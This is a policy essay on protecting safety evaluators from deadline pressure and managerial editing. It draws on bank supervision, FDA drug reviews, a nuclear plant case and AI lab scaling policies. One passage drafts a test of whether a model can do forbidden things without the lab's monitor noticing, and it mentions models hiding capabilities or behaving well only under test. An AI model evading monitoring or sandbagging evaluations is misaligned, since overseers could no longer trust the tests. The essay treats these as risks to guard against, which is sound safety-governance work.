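Federal Reserve supervisors had noticed many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses before it failed, according to a review that Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, published in April 2023. They made six findings about the bank's access to cash in November 2021 and three about its management and risk controls in May 2022. They downgraded the bank that August and began drafting a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement that would have committed it to fixing the problems. They were still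 working on it on 9 March 2023, when depositors withdrew $42 billion. Regulators closed the bank the next day, with 31 findings still open, about three times as many as at similar banks.

Nobody had overruled these findings, but no rule set a deadline for the bank to resolve them or a consequence for missing it. Supervisors therefore had to make the case for each new step. Staff told Barr's team that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. In 2024 the GAO recommended that the Federal Reserve adopt clearer, measurable criteria for when supervisors must take stronger action.

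Deadlines alone might not have saved the bank. Barr also concluded that supervisors had not grasped how vulnerable it was, and they made no formal finding on its interest-rate risk until November 2022. A faster agreement might therefore have focused on the wrong repairs.

### What deadlines did to drug review

Fixed dates can also weaken evaluation if they limit how much time evaluators have. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that fund much of the FDA's reviewing, and in return the agency has accepted target dates. For most of that time, it has aimed to act on 90% of standard applications within ten or twelve months and on urgent ones within six. A drug isn't approved automatically if the agency misses its target, and the agency can meet the target by sending the company a list of deficiencies. But Congress must renew the fees every five years, so the agency has good reason to keep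 to its dates.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals under the targets bunched in the weeks just before the deadline. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time. The deadline group had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8) and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind (1.2 to 20.5).

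The intervals are wide because few drugs had serious problems. FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that the agency's own figures showed no significant link. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected the data and maintained that the association held. In 2012, Carpenter and three other colleagues found the association again in a larger analysis, which also suggested that deadlines cut short the last stage of deliberation. Reviewers may take longer over drugs with doubtful safety records, which would produce a similar pattern without rushing. However, the comparison group included drugs that ran past their deadlines, and those were presumably hard cases too.

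Faster review also helped patients. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that quicker access to drugs under the fee programme saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 were lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. Together, the studies moderately support the view that an approaching deadline makes reviewers miss problems, but they do not support the view that slower review is always better.

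### How long outsiders get to test frontier models

An AI launch date puts evaluators under more pressure than an FDA target does, because a lab can usually launch on the planned date whether or not outside testers have finished. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the testing periods that labs and evaluators have disclosed. An AI model did most of the research for it, and a person spot-checked the results. The table gives the testing periods for 2025 and early 2026, taken from METR's reports and the labs' system cards (the technical reports published with each model).

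| Model | Launch | Outside testing before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR, mostly within one week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR, 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR, three weeks (15 days by OpenAI's count) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR, three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, access 7 days before launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR, two weeks |
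| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK institute, 8 days; CAISI, one week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK institute, 3 working days; CAISI, one week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, 8 days |

The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most severe risks and testing methods. None of these evaluations lasted that long. METR came closest with GPT-5, which it first received four weeks before launch. The British institute had three working days with Opus 4.6, less time than its automated checks alone usually take. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of that model because it expected the necessary experiments would take a long time.

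Labs don't disclose most testing periods, so these may not be typical. Embedded evaluators can also now start work well before a launch. There is little sign of a binding minimum testing period. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework doesn't set one. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but has not published it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

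A minimum period before public release would not cover models that a lab already uses internally. In November 2026 Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period for one internal use. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait that long before using the model for research to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticized 14 days as hopelessly short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the wait, if Anthropic kept to it, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Anthropic's chief executive recommends for legislation would delay it by about two months. Anthropic intends the wait to slow AI's self-improvement, not to help evaluators, but evaluators could use the time if they had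 access from the first day.

### Davis-Besse, 2001–2002

Even a regulator with the power to close a plant can let the owner's schedule influence its deadlines. In August 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned of cracks in the metal nozzles on top of some reactor vessels, and asked owners of the most vulnerable plants to inspect them by 31 December. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March. In November the Commission's staff drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year, but they never issued it. FirstEnergy offered to shut down earlier than it had planned, and the two sides agreed on 16 February 2002.

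The inspection found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the vessel's lid, which was worse than cracks. Only a stainless-steel lining about a third of an inch thick was left to contain the reactor's high-pressure water.

That December, the Commission's inspector general reported that a desire to limit FirstEnergy's costs had largely driven the decision to wait. He added that the agency seemed to demand absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant. The Commission's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected the criticism and said the staff had decided on safety grounds. The staff had estimated the extra risk and judged it acceptable, but they had relied on poor information. FirstEnergy admitted in 2006 that its employees had misled the Commission about earlier inspections, and paid $28 million.

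The 47 extra days probably made little difference to a hole that had been growing for years, and no accident followed. The case is still useful because the Commission had set a date without deciding what would happen to a plant that missed it. Its staff therefore had to prove that a shutdown was necessary, instead of FirstEnergy having to prove that waiting was safe. In 2004 the GAO recommended a well-defined process for deciding when to shut down a plant, but the Commission disagreed that it needed one.

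### OpenAI's two frameworks

Unlike FirstEnergy, a lab can rewrite the rule. OpenAI has not weakened its Preparedness Framework since April 2025, but in May 2026 it added the Frontier Governance Framework, in which it promises less. The newer framework is the one that California can enforce with fines.

The newer document sorts models into three tiers, and its top cybersecurity tier describes much the same abilities as Critical in the Preparedness Framework. Reaching Critical obliges OpenAI to halt development, but reaching the newer tier does not. Instead, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, and it uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a tier. Not For Private Gain lists further differences. The older framework provides for outside organisations to test models and safeguards, while under the newer one OpenAI "may" seek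 outside input. The older framework also covers models that OpenAI uses only internally, while the newer one mostly covers released models.

OpenAI wrote the new document to meet legal requirements and still calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach. Companies commonly promise less where a broken promise carries a fine, so the new document's weaker promises don't prove that OpenAI plans to abandon the stricter rules. The new document also usefully commits OpenAI to writing down why it considers a model's risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. OpenAI also reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were.

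OpenAI can change the newer framework quite easily. Its legal department runs the process, and the company presents important changes to the board's Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", but the committee does not have to approve them. OpenAI has 30 days after a change to publish it with the reasons. It could therefore loosen a threshold, launch a model under the new wording and explain the change afterwards. The Preparedness Framework has its own escape clause, which lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly.

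### Anthropic's changing policy

Anthropic's first scaling policy, published in September 2023, defined safety levels with required safeguards. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company wrote that these levels implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists later changes to the commitments.

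In October 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, because the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Evaluators would instead argue that a model was far enough from a threshold. Anthropic also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because it had found that the shorter interval pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below.

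The May 2025 change came closest to a launch. On 14 May Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third safety level so that the standard no longer required protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that level. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it when it was about to release a model that the standard would cover.

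Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed the general commitment to pause, and Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results too, and stronger models come out before such studies finish. Governments had moved slowly, and Anthropic thought it might be unable to reach the highest security levels without their help. It also argued that a company that paused alone might leave AI development to less careful rivals. Anthropic told Business Insider that "heightened competition" had played a part, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

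Anthropic's remaining firm commitments to delay apply only if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic judges whether either situation exists, and neither resembles the close race it describes today. It added a safeguard for the more likely case, in which it justifies going ahead largely because rivals' models pose similar risks. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must then both approve.

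People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change posted on the day of its release, points out that the policy had always allowed for revision, including when rivals made no similar commitments. The post concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A reader replied under the LessWrong copy that Anthropic employees had told them "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy did bind the company. Both accounts can be accurate, and in either case an evaluator who relied on the promise to pause would have lost that protection.

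In July 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation and seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic specified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if it would have been much slower without AI. METR's later estimate of Anthropic's pace was too rough to settle whether it had doubled. METR's baseline may differ from the policy's, but the estimate shows how much can depend on who decides whether a result near the threshold crosses it.

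### Rigid rules and immature tests

A rigid threshold can be wrong in ways that nobody foresaw. Capital ratios failed to show that Silicon Valley Bank was in trouble, and evaluators may learn nothing about a 2026 model from a test they chose in 2024. Anthropic now writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Lifland likewise thinks that contested judgments about blocking a model are unavoidable given the current science.

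Discretion can also produce more caution than the rules require. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that make up the model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his statement that no safety incident had prompted the delay. The scaling policy did not require it. But the people who chose the delay can also end it, and evaluators cannot hold the company to a standard that it hasn't published.

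Immature science is a good reason to keep thresholds flexible, but the rest of the commitment should be rigid. No better test is needed to set a minimum testing time of 20 business days, to withhold untested models from release, or to forbid rule changes during testing. The threshold should combine a number with the evaluators' judgment, so that a model can fail even when its score is acceptable. The GAO wanted something similar for banks when it asked for triggers other than capital.

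### A sample commitment

The following draft covers one danger, a model that can do forbidden things without the lab's monitoring system noticing. The numbers are illustrative.

1. Before we release a new model, or let it work unsupervised inside the company, our evaluators and one outside organisation will have the final version for at least 20 business days. If we then change it in a way that could affect the results, they will have ten more. Urgent repairs to a released model may go out first if they add no new abilities.
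2. The evaluators will set the model 60 new tasks, each with an instruction to do something forbidden without our monitoring catching it. If it never succeeds, it passes. If it succeeds one to three times, they will set 120 more tasks, and it passes if its total is still no more than three. Otherwise it fails.
3. The lead evaluator may also fail the model in writing, for example because it seems to be hiding what it can do.
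4. We will not release a model that fails. At most 50 named employees may use it, and a person must approve everything it does outside a sealed test environment. We may improve our monitoring and retest it twice, with new tasks each time.
5. If the tests are unfinished, or nobody has signed a decision, clause 4 applies.
6. We may tighten these rules at any time. A looser rule takes effect 90 days after we publish it with our reasons, and never applies to a model already in testing.

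The test measures the model and the monitoring together so that the lab can get a model released by building a better monitor. It also allows for bad luck. A model that evades monitoring 1% of the time would pass about 91% of the time, while one that evades it 5% of the time would pass only about 6% of the time. Retests would increase the second model's chance of passing by luck. If the lab's changes to its monitoring achieved nothing, that model would have about a 17% chance of passing at least once in three attempts and about a 45% chance in ten, so the draft limits retests to two.

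These figures assume the tasks are independent of each other and resemble real work, and the model tries as hard in a test as it would elsewhere. The last assumption is the weakest, since a model that recognises a test can behave well until it is over. Clause 3 is meant for that case, but it works only if the evaluator is willing to fail a model with a clean score.

A lab that adopted the draft when its competitors had not would also give up part of its lead with every model. Twenty business days is four weeks, and Amodei describes the leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart. Clause 6 would let the lab withdraw after 90 days. A law that set the same minimum period and default for every frontier developer would remove most of the competitive disadvantage within one country, and executives could no longer loosen the rule themselves.

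## Recording the evaluator's finding before managers can change it

A fixed threshold does little good if a manager can soften the evaluators' draft conclusion about whether a model has crossed it. The evaluators and the manager then appear to agree, so there is no override to record. OpenAI's promise to document the reports that reach its Safety Advisory Group does not cover earlier drafts.

### The US rule on drug reviews

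In 2007 Congress protected the FDA's reviewers from this kind of editing. Under the section of the U.S. Code (2020) that governs new drugs, a scientific review counts as the work of the reviewer who wrote it. Once the review is final, neither managers nor the reviewer may alter it, so a manager gains nothing by then pressing the reviewer for a rewrite.

The same amendment requires the FDA to publish its file on a drug after approving it. The deadline is 30 days after approval if the drug has a new active ingredient, and 30 days after the third freedom-of-information request for other drugs. The file must include the agency's review documents and a summary of what each discipline concluded. The summary must describe disagreements within the review team, how the agency resolved them, and why anyone refused to concur. Senior officials who disagree with the summary can't change it and must write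 a separate review.

The rule protects only final reviews, so a supervisor can still pressure a reviewer who is writing a draft. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, surveyed FDA scientists in 2006, the year before the law passed. About 18% of the nearly 1,000 who replied said that someone had asked them, for non-scientific reasons, to inappropriately leave out or change information or conclusions in a scientific document. Only about a sixth of those surveyed replied, and scientists with a grievance were probably more likely to do so. The law would have stopped only the requests made after a review was final.

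The duty to publish also depends on approval, so the law doesn't require the FDA to release its reviews of drugs it rejects. That makes some sense for medicines, which stay off the market without approval. But an AI model can do harm before launch, so an equivalent rule for AI should take effect when evaluators finish their tests.

### How the FDIC edited its examiners' reports

No such law protects examiners at the FDIC, which insures deposits and supervises most US banks. Before examining a small bank, the examiner in charge writes a plan listing the areas of highest risk. After the examination, the examiner drafts a report, and a case manager in the regional office reviews it. The case manager can change the draft, but must discuss significant changes with the examiner and take any unresolved disagreement to the regional director.

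GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2020) compared these rules with the files of ten banks and drew on interviews with 44 of the FDIC's examination staff. Two of the eight small-bank reports left out high-risk areas that the plan had listed. One omitted three of six areas and the other four of eight, yet both files stated that the examiners had followed the plan. FDIC officials explained that reports mostly discuss problems, so the examiners may have checked those areas and found nothing wrong, but the files didn't show whether they had. The three areas missing from the first report all concerned exposure to market risk, and the FDIC had just raised the bank's rating for market risk to the highest grade.

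GAO also looked at five serious concerns that case managers had marked as resolved. The FDIC's tracking system did not contain enough information to understand any of these decisions, and in two cases the bank had only promised to act. The FDIC generally deleted examiners' working papers after one examination cycle if a bank's rating was satisfactory, so anyone who later suspected that a manager had softened a report would have had only the final version to read.

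The sample was too small to show how common these problems were. The FDIC neither agreed nor disagreed with GAO's recommendations, but it adopted three of the four. According to GAO, the FDIC now keeps working papers for three examination cycles, and a more senior manager must approve a case manager's evidence that a bank has fixed a serious concern. It declined to make case managers document how examiners had dealt with every high-risk area in the plan.

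After Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in 2023, Congress asked GAO to look at how supervisors pursue their concerns. GAO's *Escalating Supervisory Concerns* (November 2024) drew on supervisory documents from 60 institutions and interviews with 109 examiners at the three federal bank regulators. For two of the four FDIC-supervised institutions covered by the interviews, examiners said managers had substantially changed or deleted findings without their input. One examiner in charge learned that findings were missing only on seeing the final report as it went to the bank. The FDIC already required case managers to explain substantive changes on a feedback form, so a written rule alone was evidently not enough.

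The auditors also worried that case managers could grow too close to the banks. Examiners of two institutions described biased behaviour by case managers, including possibly inappropriate informal meetings with banks. The FDIC moved examiners in charge of large banks to another bank after five years but had no such rule for case managers. The other two regulators rotated people in similar roles every five years.

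In a reply printed with GAO's report, the FDIC objected that the auditors had relied on examiners' accounts without interviewing the managers involved. It said edits didn't always favour banks, since one team had complained that managers added a violation. It also said reviewers had a duty to change findings that the evidence didn't support. The FDIC rejected compulsory rotation for case managers because they work mainly from regional offices, handle more than 26 banks each on average, and provide continuity when examiners rotate.

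These are reasonable objections, and interviews about four institutions can't establish how often managers changed findings or whether the changes were justified. GAO had promised the examiners anonymity, partly because they feared retaliation, so it couldn't give the FDIC the details it needed to respond to each case. A complete log of edits would have let the auditors check the examiners' complaints without exposing anyone or relying on either side's word.

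The FDIC has since accepted part of the criticism. In *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter dated 8 June, GAO's acting head told the FDIC's chairman that the agency now requires managers to consult the examination team before they make substantive changes to findings about large banks. The letter listed the rotation of case managers as still to be done. In a related recommendation in 2019, GAO told the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, to document the internal deliberations behind its examiners' important decisions. GAO now counts that recommendation as implemented.

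### Deference and consensus at the New York Fed

Evaluators may soften a finding before any manager asks them to. In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine how the New York Fed had supervised Wall Street before the financial crisis. Beim interviewed its staff and found that they deferred too much to the banks and to their own superiors. Some wanted to know what their boss thought before they gave an opinion. One employee reported seeing regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

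Beim also criticised the New York Fed's attachment to consensus. Staff pared issues down until everyone could accept them, which often meant weaker wording and weaker demands on the bank. His report was confidential until the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission released it. It relies on interviews, so it can't show how many findings staff weakened. But the people he interviewed had little reason to flatter him, and the New York Fed itself had commissioned the report.

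Two years later the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, to examine legal and compliance matters at Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Federal Reserve's guidance. Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team at Goldman, disagreed and pointed to a passage about conflicts in Goldman's code of conduct. He pressed her to drop the claim that Goldman had no policy. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after about seven months.

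Segarra sued in 2013, alleging that the New York Fed had fired her for refusing to change her finding. The New York Fed said it had fired her only for her performance. In April 2014 a federal judge, Ronnie Abrams, threw out the case because the law Segarra relied on protects employees who report a possible violation of a law or regulation, and Abrams held that the Federal Reserve's guidance was only advisory. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2015. Neither court decided whether Segarra's finding was correct or why she lost her job.

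Silva may have had a point, since a passage in a code of conduct could disprove the finding "Goldman has no policy" without disproving "Goldman has no policy that meets the guidance". If Segarra had signed a finding and Silva had attached a written objection, another official could have compared the code with the guidance and decided who was right. Instead, outsiders learned how the argument had gone mainly because Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published parts of the recordings in September 2014. According to GAO, the Federal Reserve's regional banks now each have a process for recording and reviewing divergent views.

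### A procedure for AI evaluations

A lab or government institute could combine the FDA's rule about finished reviews with the FDIC's practice of planning examinations in writing. For any evaluation that could show a model has crossed a danger threshold, the procedure might work as follows.

1. **Plan.** Before testing starts, the lead evaluator files a plan with someone outside the product team, such as the secretary of the board's safety committee. It lists the tests, the tools and number of attempts the model will get, and the result that will lead to each conclusion. Evaluators may depart from the plan, but they must record when and why.
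2. **Finding.** A second evaluator checks the draft for mistakes. The lead evaluator then signs it within three working days of the last test, before managers or product staff see it. The finding must cover every item in the plan, even if only to report that a test found nothing or that nobody ran it.
3. **Time stamp.** The lab registers the signed file with an outside party on the same day.
4. **Change log.** Every later change gets an entry with the old and new wording, the author, the time, the reason and whether the lead evaluator agrees. Factual corrections and changed judgments go in separate columns.
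5. **Storage.** The lab keeps the plan, the signed finding, the log and the test transcripts for at least five years after it retires the model. The board's safety committee and any embedded evaluators can read them all.

The outside party can time-stamp the finding without seeing it. The lab uses a program to turn the signed file into a *hash*, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single word. The lab sends only the hash to the outside party, which records when it arrived. Nobody can work out the finding from the hash, but anyone later given the file can recompute the hash and confirm that it matches.

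A factual correction fixes something both sides can check, such as a miscounted score, while a changed judgment alters the interpretation of the results. If the evaluator disputes that a change is factual, it goes in the log's judgment column. Only the evaluator may change the judgment in the finding. A manager who disagrees writes a separate statement, as a senior FDA official must. The log can also record what a lab redacts from an outside evaluator's report.

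FDIC managers seem to have skipped a required form, so a lab shouldn't rely on busy people to remember the log. The software that sends findings to decision-makers should block any finding that doesn't have its log attached.

The procedure protects the finding least before the evaluator signs it. A hash can prove that nobody has changed a file since a certain time, but not that the evaluator wrote it freely. The three-day limit and the ban on early reading give managers less opportunity to interfere, but they do little to protect the judgment of an evaluator who already knows what the boss wants, which was much of the problem Beim described.

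### From "crosses" to "approaches"

Suppose a lab is testing whether a model can break into computer systems without help. The plan sets 40 tasks and allows ten attempts at each. If the model completes at least half the tasks, it crosses the threshold, and the lab may not release it without stronger safeguards. The model completes 22. The log for the following days might look like this.

| Entry | Author | Factual correction | Changed judgment | Reason given | Evaluator agrees |
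|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 March, 17:40 | Lead evaluator | – | – | Signed finding: 22 of 40 tasks, "crosses the threshold" | – |
| 17 March, 10:15 | Test engineer | Score becomes 20 of 38 | – | Two of the completed tasks had an answer file left in them by mistake | Yes |
| 19 March, 18:05 | Head of product | – | Score becomes 17 of 38, and "crosses" becomes "approaches" | Three tasks took nine or ten attempts, and real attackers would give up sooner | No |

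Without the log, executives would read that the model had completed 17 of 38 tasks, or 45%, and was approaching the threshold. Nothing would look wrong. With the log, they can see that the model was still over the threshold, at 53%, after the engineer's correction. The finding changed to "approaching" only because the head of product discounted three successes. They can also see that the plan, written before anyone knew the results, allowed ten attempts, that the head of product wanted fewer and was responsible for the launch, and that the evaluator objected.

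Under the procedure, the finding would still read "20 of 38 tasks, crosses the threshold", with the head of product's argument beside it. That argument might be right. If each attempt costs thousands of dollars, few criminals would pay for ten, although a government might. Executives could accept the argument and release the model, but they would have to overrule the finding to do so.

The evaluator might also have changed the finding voluntarily. The log would then contain a third entry with "yes" in the last column, and a reader could ask why the evaluator had abandoned the plan without running a new test. The reader couldn't tell from the log whether the head of product had persuaded the evaluator or worn them down.

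The original verb, "crosses", was also less certain than it looked. The score of 53% came from only 38 tasks, so the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 37% to 68%. A careful finding would give that range and explain that "crosses" follows from the rule in the plan. Otherwise a manager could accurately cite the uncertainty as a reason to prefer "approaches".

### Errors and defensive writing

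Evaluators make mistakes, and a frozen finding preserves them. A lawyer or journalist might later quote the 22 of 40 in the example and ignore the correction made the next morning. The FDIC was right that somebody has to change findings the evidence doesn't support. The procedure allows that, since the corrected version goes to the decision-makers and the original stays in the file for comparison. The lab should put a notice of any correction at the top of the original so that nobody mistakes it for the current version.

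Defensive writing is harder to prevent. Evaluators who know that a court may read their words could hedge every sentence, or settle difficult questions by phone and write down only what seems safe. Managers might do the same with their objections, leaving a log that has every required entry but almost no useful information.

However, the New York Fed's staff were guarded even without such a log, because they feared their superiors' disapproval. Protecting the finding should reduce that fear, though it also increases the fear of outsiders. Labs can limit the fear of outsiders by freezing only the signed finding, not earlier notes and drafts. They should also ask evaluators to state how confident they are, and should not count corrected errors against them in performance reviews.

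The best time to sign seems to be after another evaluator has checked the draft but before any manager has read it. The check would delay the signature by a day or two, which gives managers longer to apply pressure, but it would catch most simple mistakes, such as the stray answer files, before they enter the signed record. For routine tests that can't affect a release decision, an ordinary document with its edit history switched on is probably enough.

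## Requiring overrides to be written, reasoned and disclosed

A signed finding records what evaluators concluded, but not why someone with more authority overruled them. At the FDA, the head of a centre who approves a drug against the reviewers' advice writes a memo giving reasons, and the agency publishes it with the reviews. Officials did this three times for drugs from Sarepta Therapeutics, so outsiders can compare their reasons with what happened later.

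### Eteplirsen, 2016

Duchenne muscular dystrophy affects about one boy in 3,600. These boys lack dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells from strain, so they gradually lose the ability to walk and usually die young. Sarepta designed the drug eteplirsen so that the roughly 13% of patients with a suitable mutation would produce a shortened form of dystrophin.

The FDA can grant *accelerated approval* to a drug for a serious disease before anyone has shown that it helps patients. The company must show that the drug changes a laboratory measurement, called a *surrogate endpoint*, in a way that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then confirm that benefit in a further trial.

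Sarepta's first trial had only 12 boys. A 2013 paper reported large increases in their dystrophin, but FDA inspectors found the laboratory methods unreliable. The best evidence came from a second trial, which compared muscle samples from 12 other boys before and after 48 weeks of treatment. Their dystrophin rose by an average of 0.2–0.3% of the normal level, and only one boy gained more than 1%.

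Janet Woodcock directed the FDA's drug centre. Ellis Unger, two levels below her, ran the office that would normally have decided the application. They agreed that dystrophin was the right thing to measure and that the increase was real, but disagreed over whether such a small increase was reasonably likely to help patients. Unger accepted that some patients might benefit, but thought a possibility did not meet the standard. He noted that experts thought patients needed about 10% of the normal dystrophin level, and that the boys in the first trial had declined much like untreated boys. He compared the effect to clearing a thirty-second of an inch from ten inches of snow, and wanted Sarepta to test higher doses. The review team unanimously agreed with him, and the FDA's outside advisers voted 7–6 against accelerated approval.

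Woodcock replied in a memo of 14 July 2016 that nobody had established a minimum useful level of dystrophin. Laboratories measured it in different ways, and some patients with very little of it had milder disease. She thought that even six more months of walking would matter to a boy. She conceded that dystrophin did not closely track the boys' walking distance, but found that it tracked their scores on a broader movement scale. She thought "the greatest flexibility possible" was justified because the disease was fatal and rare and had no approved treatment.

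Outsiders can weigh those grounds, but the memo left one out. In *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen*, the acting chief scientist, Borio (2016), reported that Woodcock had also said Sarepta "needed to be capitalized". Woodcock warned that without approval, the company could not afford to keep studying eteplirsen and its other, similar drugs. According to Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval After Eteplirsen*, the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, accepted her statement that she had based her decision on the science. Worrying about the company's survival was reasonable, since a bankrupt company cannot finish a trial, but nobody reading the memo would know that she had considered it.

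Woodcock also decided too early. She told the reviewers on 4 May that she intended to approve the drug, before she had seen even their draft reviews, and she signed her memo before Unger had finished his. When she circulated a draft in July, most of the reviewers either said nothing or corrected facts. They told Borio that they saw no point in arguing. Sarepta had direct access to her. Citeline's *Sarepta Complained To Woodcock About Exondys 51 Review Early And Often* describes emails in which company officials complained to her about the reviewers' requests and begged for approval.

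### What the FDA's dispute board could decide

Unger appealed on 18 July. Under the drug centre's rules, a scientist who disagrees with a decision first takes the dispute in writing to the next manager up, and can continue as far as the centre director. If the consequences for public health are serious enough, the scientist can also ask for a special panel. One member comes from a list the scientist supplies and, if possible, another from outside the agency. The panel advises the centre director, who makes the final decision.

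A scientist who still objects can appeal to the commissioner's office, where the chief scientist chairs a review board. The board checks whether the centre followed its own procedures, heard the objector and considered all the relevant evidence, but not whether it reached the right scientific conclusion. The commissioner then decides whether to send the dispute back to the centre director.

These rules assume that the director is judging a dispute between other people, but here the director, Woodcock, was a party to it. She and Unger agreed to skip the special panel. It could have taken another 50 working days, and neither of them expected it to change Woodcock's mind. As a result, nobody formally reviewed Unger's scientific objections. The only informal review was by Woodcock herself, who, as Borio put it, "resolved the conflict in her own favor".

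The board reported on 8 August that Unger had been able to make his case and that Woodcock had considered the evidence, so it saw no reason to send the dispute back. But it called Woodcock's early involvement "troubling" and feared that she had discouraged debate. It also went beyond its remit by urging Califf to review the science himself or appoint experts to do so. Borio added her own view that the data did not support approval.

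Califf deferred to Woodcock. He later explained that a political appointee shouldn't be "delving into individual product decisions", according to BioCentury's *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision* (2016). This is a good rule for politicians, and Kathleen Sebelius broke it in the Plan B case. But Califf's deference meant that nobody independent of Woodcock ruled on the scientific question.

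Califf did take one step worth copying when he sent his draft ruling to the people involved and gave them until the end of the next day to point out factual errors. Borio replied that the draft never mentioned the 0.3% increase they were arguing about. The final version did address whether the amount was sufficient, according to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*.

The FDA approved eteplirsen on 19 September and required a trial to confirm that it preserved movement. Nearly eight years later that trial was still unfinished. Brennan (2016), in *Sarepta Wins Controversial FDA Approval for First DMD Drug*, reported an average price of $300,000 per patient. European regulators refused to approve the drug in 2018, and in November 2025 Sarepta reported that a trial of two closely related drugs had missed its main goal. Eteplirsen may still help some boys. But Unger had predicted that it would probably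 stay on the market whether or not anyone confirmed a benefit, and it stayed there for years without that confirmation.

### Elevidys, 2023–2025

Elevidys, a gene therapy for the same disease, uses a single infusion of a modified virus to carry a gene for a shortened dystrophin into the muscles. It was reviewed by a different part of the FDA, the biologics centre. In the main trial, 41 boys aged four to seven received either Elevidys or a placebo. The treated boys did no better overall than the placebo group on the North Star scale, which scores everyday movements such as standing and climbing. The clinical and statistical reviewers did not recommend approval, although the outside advisers voted 8–6 in favour.

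In June 2023 the centre's director, Marks, explained in *Center Director Decisional Memo* why he was approving Elevidys anyway. He accepted most of the reviewers' analysis but singled out the four- and five-year-olds. Treated boys of that age gained 4.3 points on the scale, compared with 1.9 on placebo, and their scores rose with the amount of new protein in their muscles. Nobody had planned to test that age group separately, and anyone who examines enough subgroups will eventually find one that did well by chance. Marks replied that boys with Duchenne often improve until about six and then decline, so younger boys might plausibly respond better. He approved Elevidys only for ages four and five, partly because the infusion produces antibodies that could prevent older boys from having a better gene therapy later.

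A larger trial, with 125 boys, was supposed to confirm the benefit but missed its main goal. Treated boys gained only 0.65 points more than the placebo group on the North Star scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). Among the four- and five-year-olds, the gap was 1.3 points, about half the gap that had persuaded Marks in 2023, and it was also not statistically significant.

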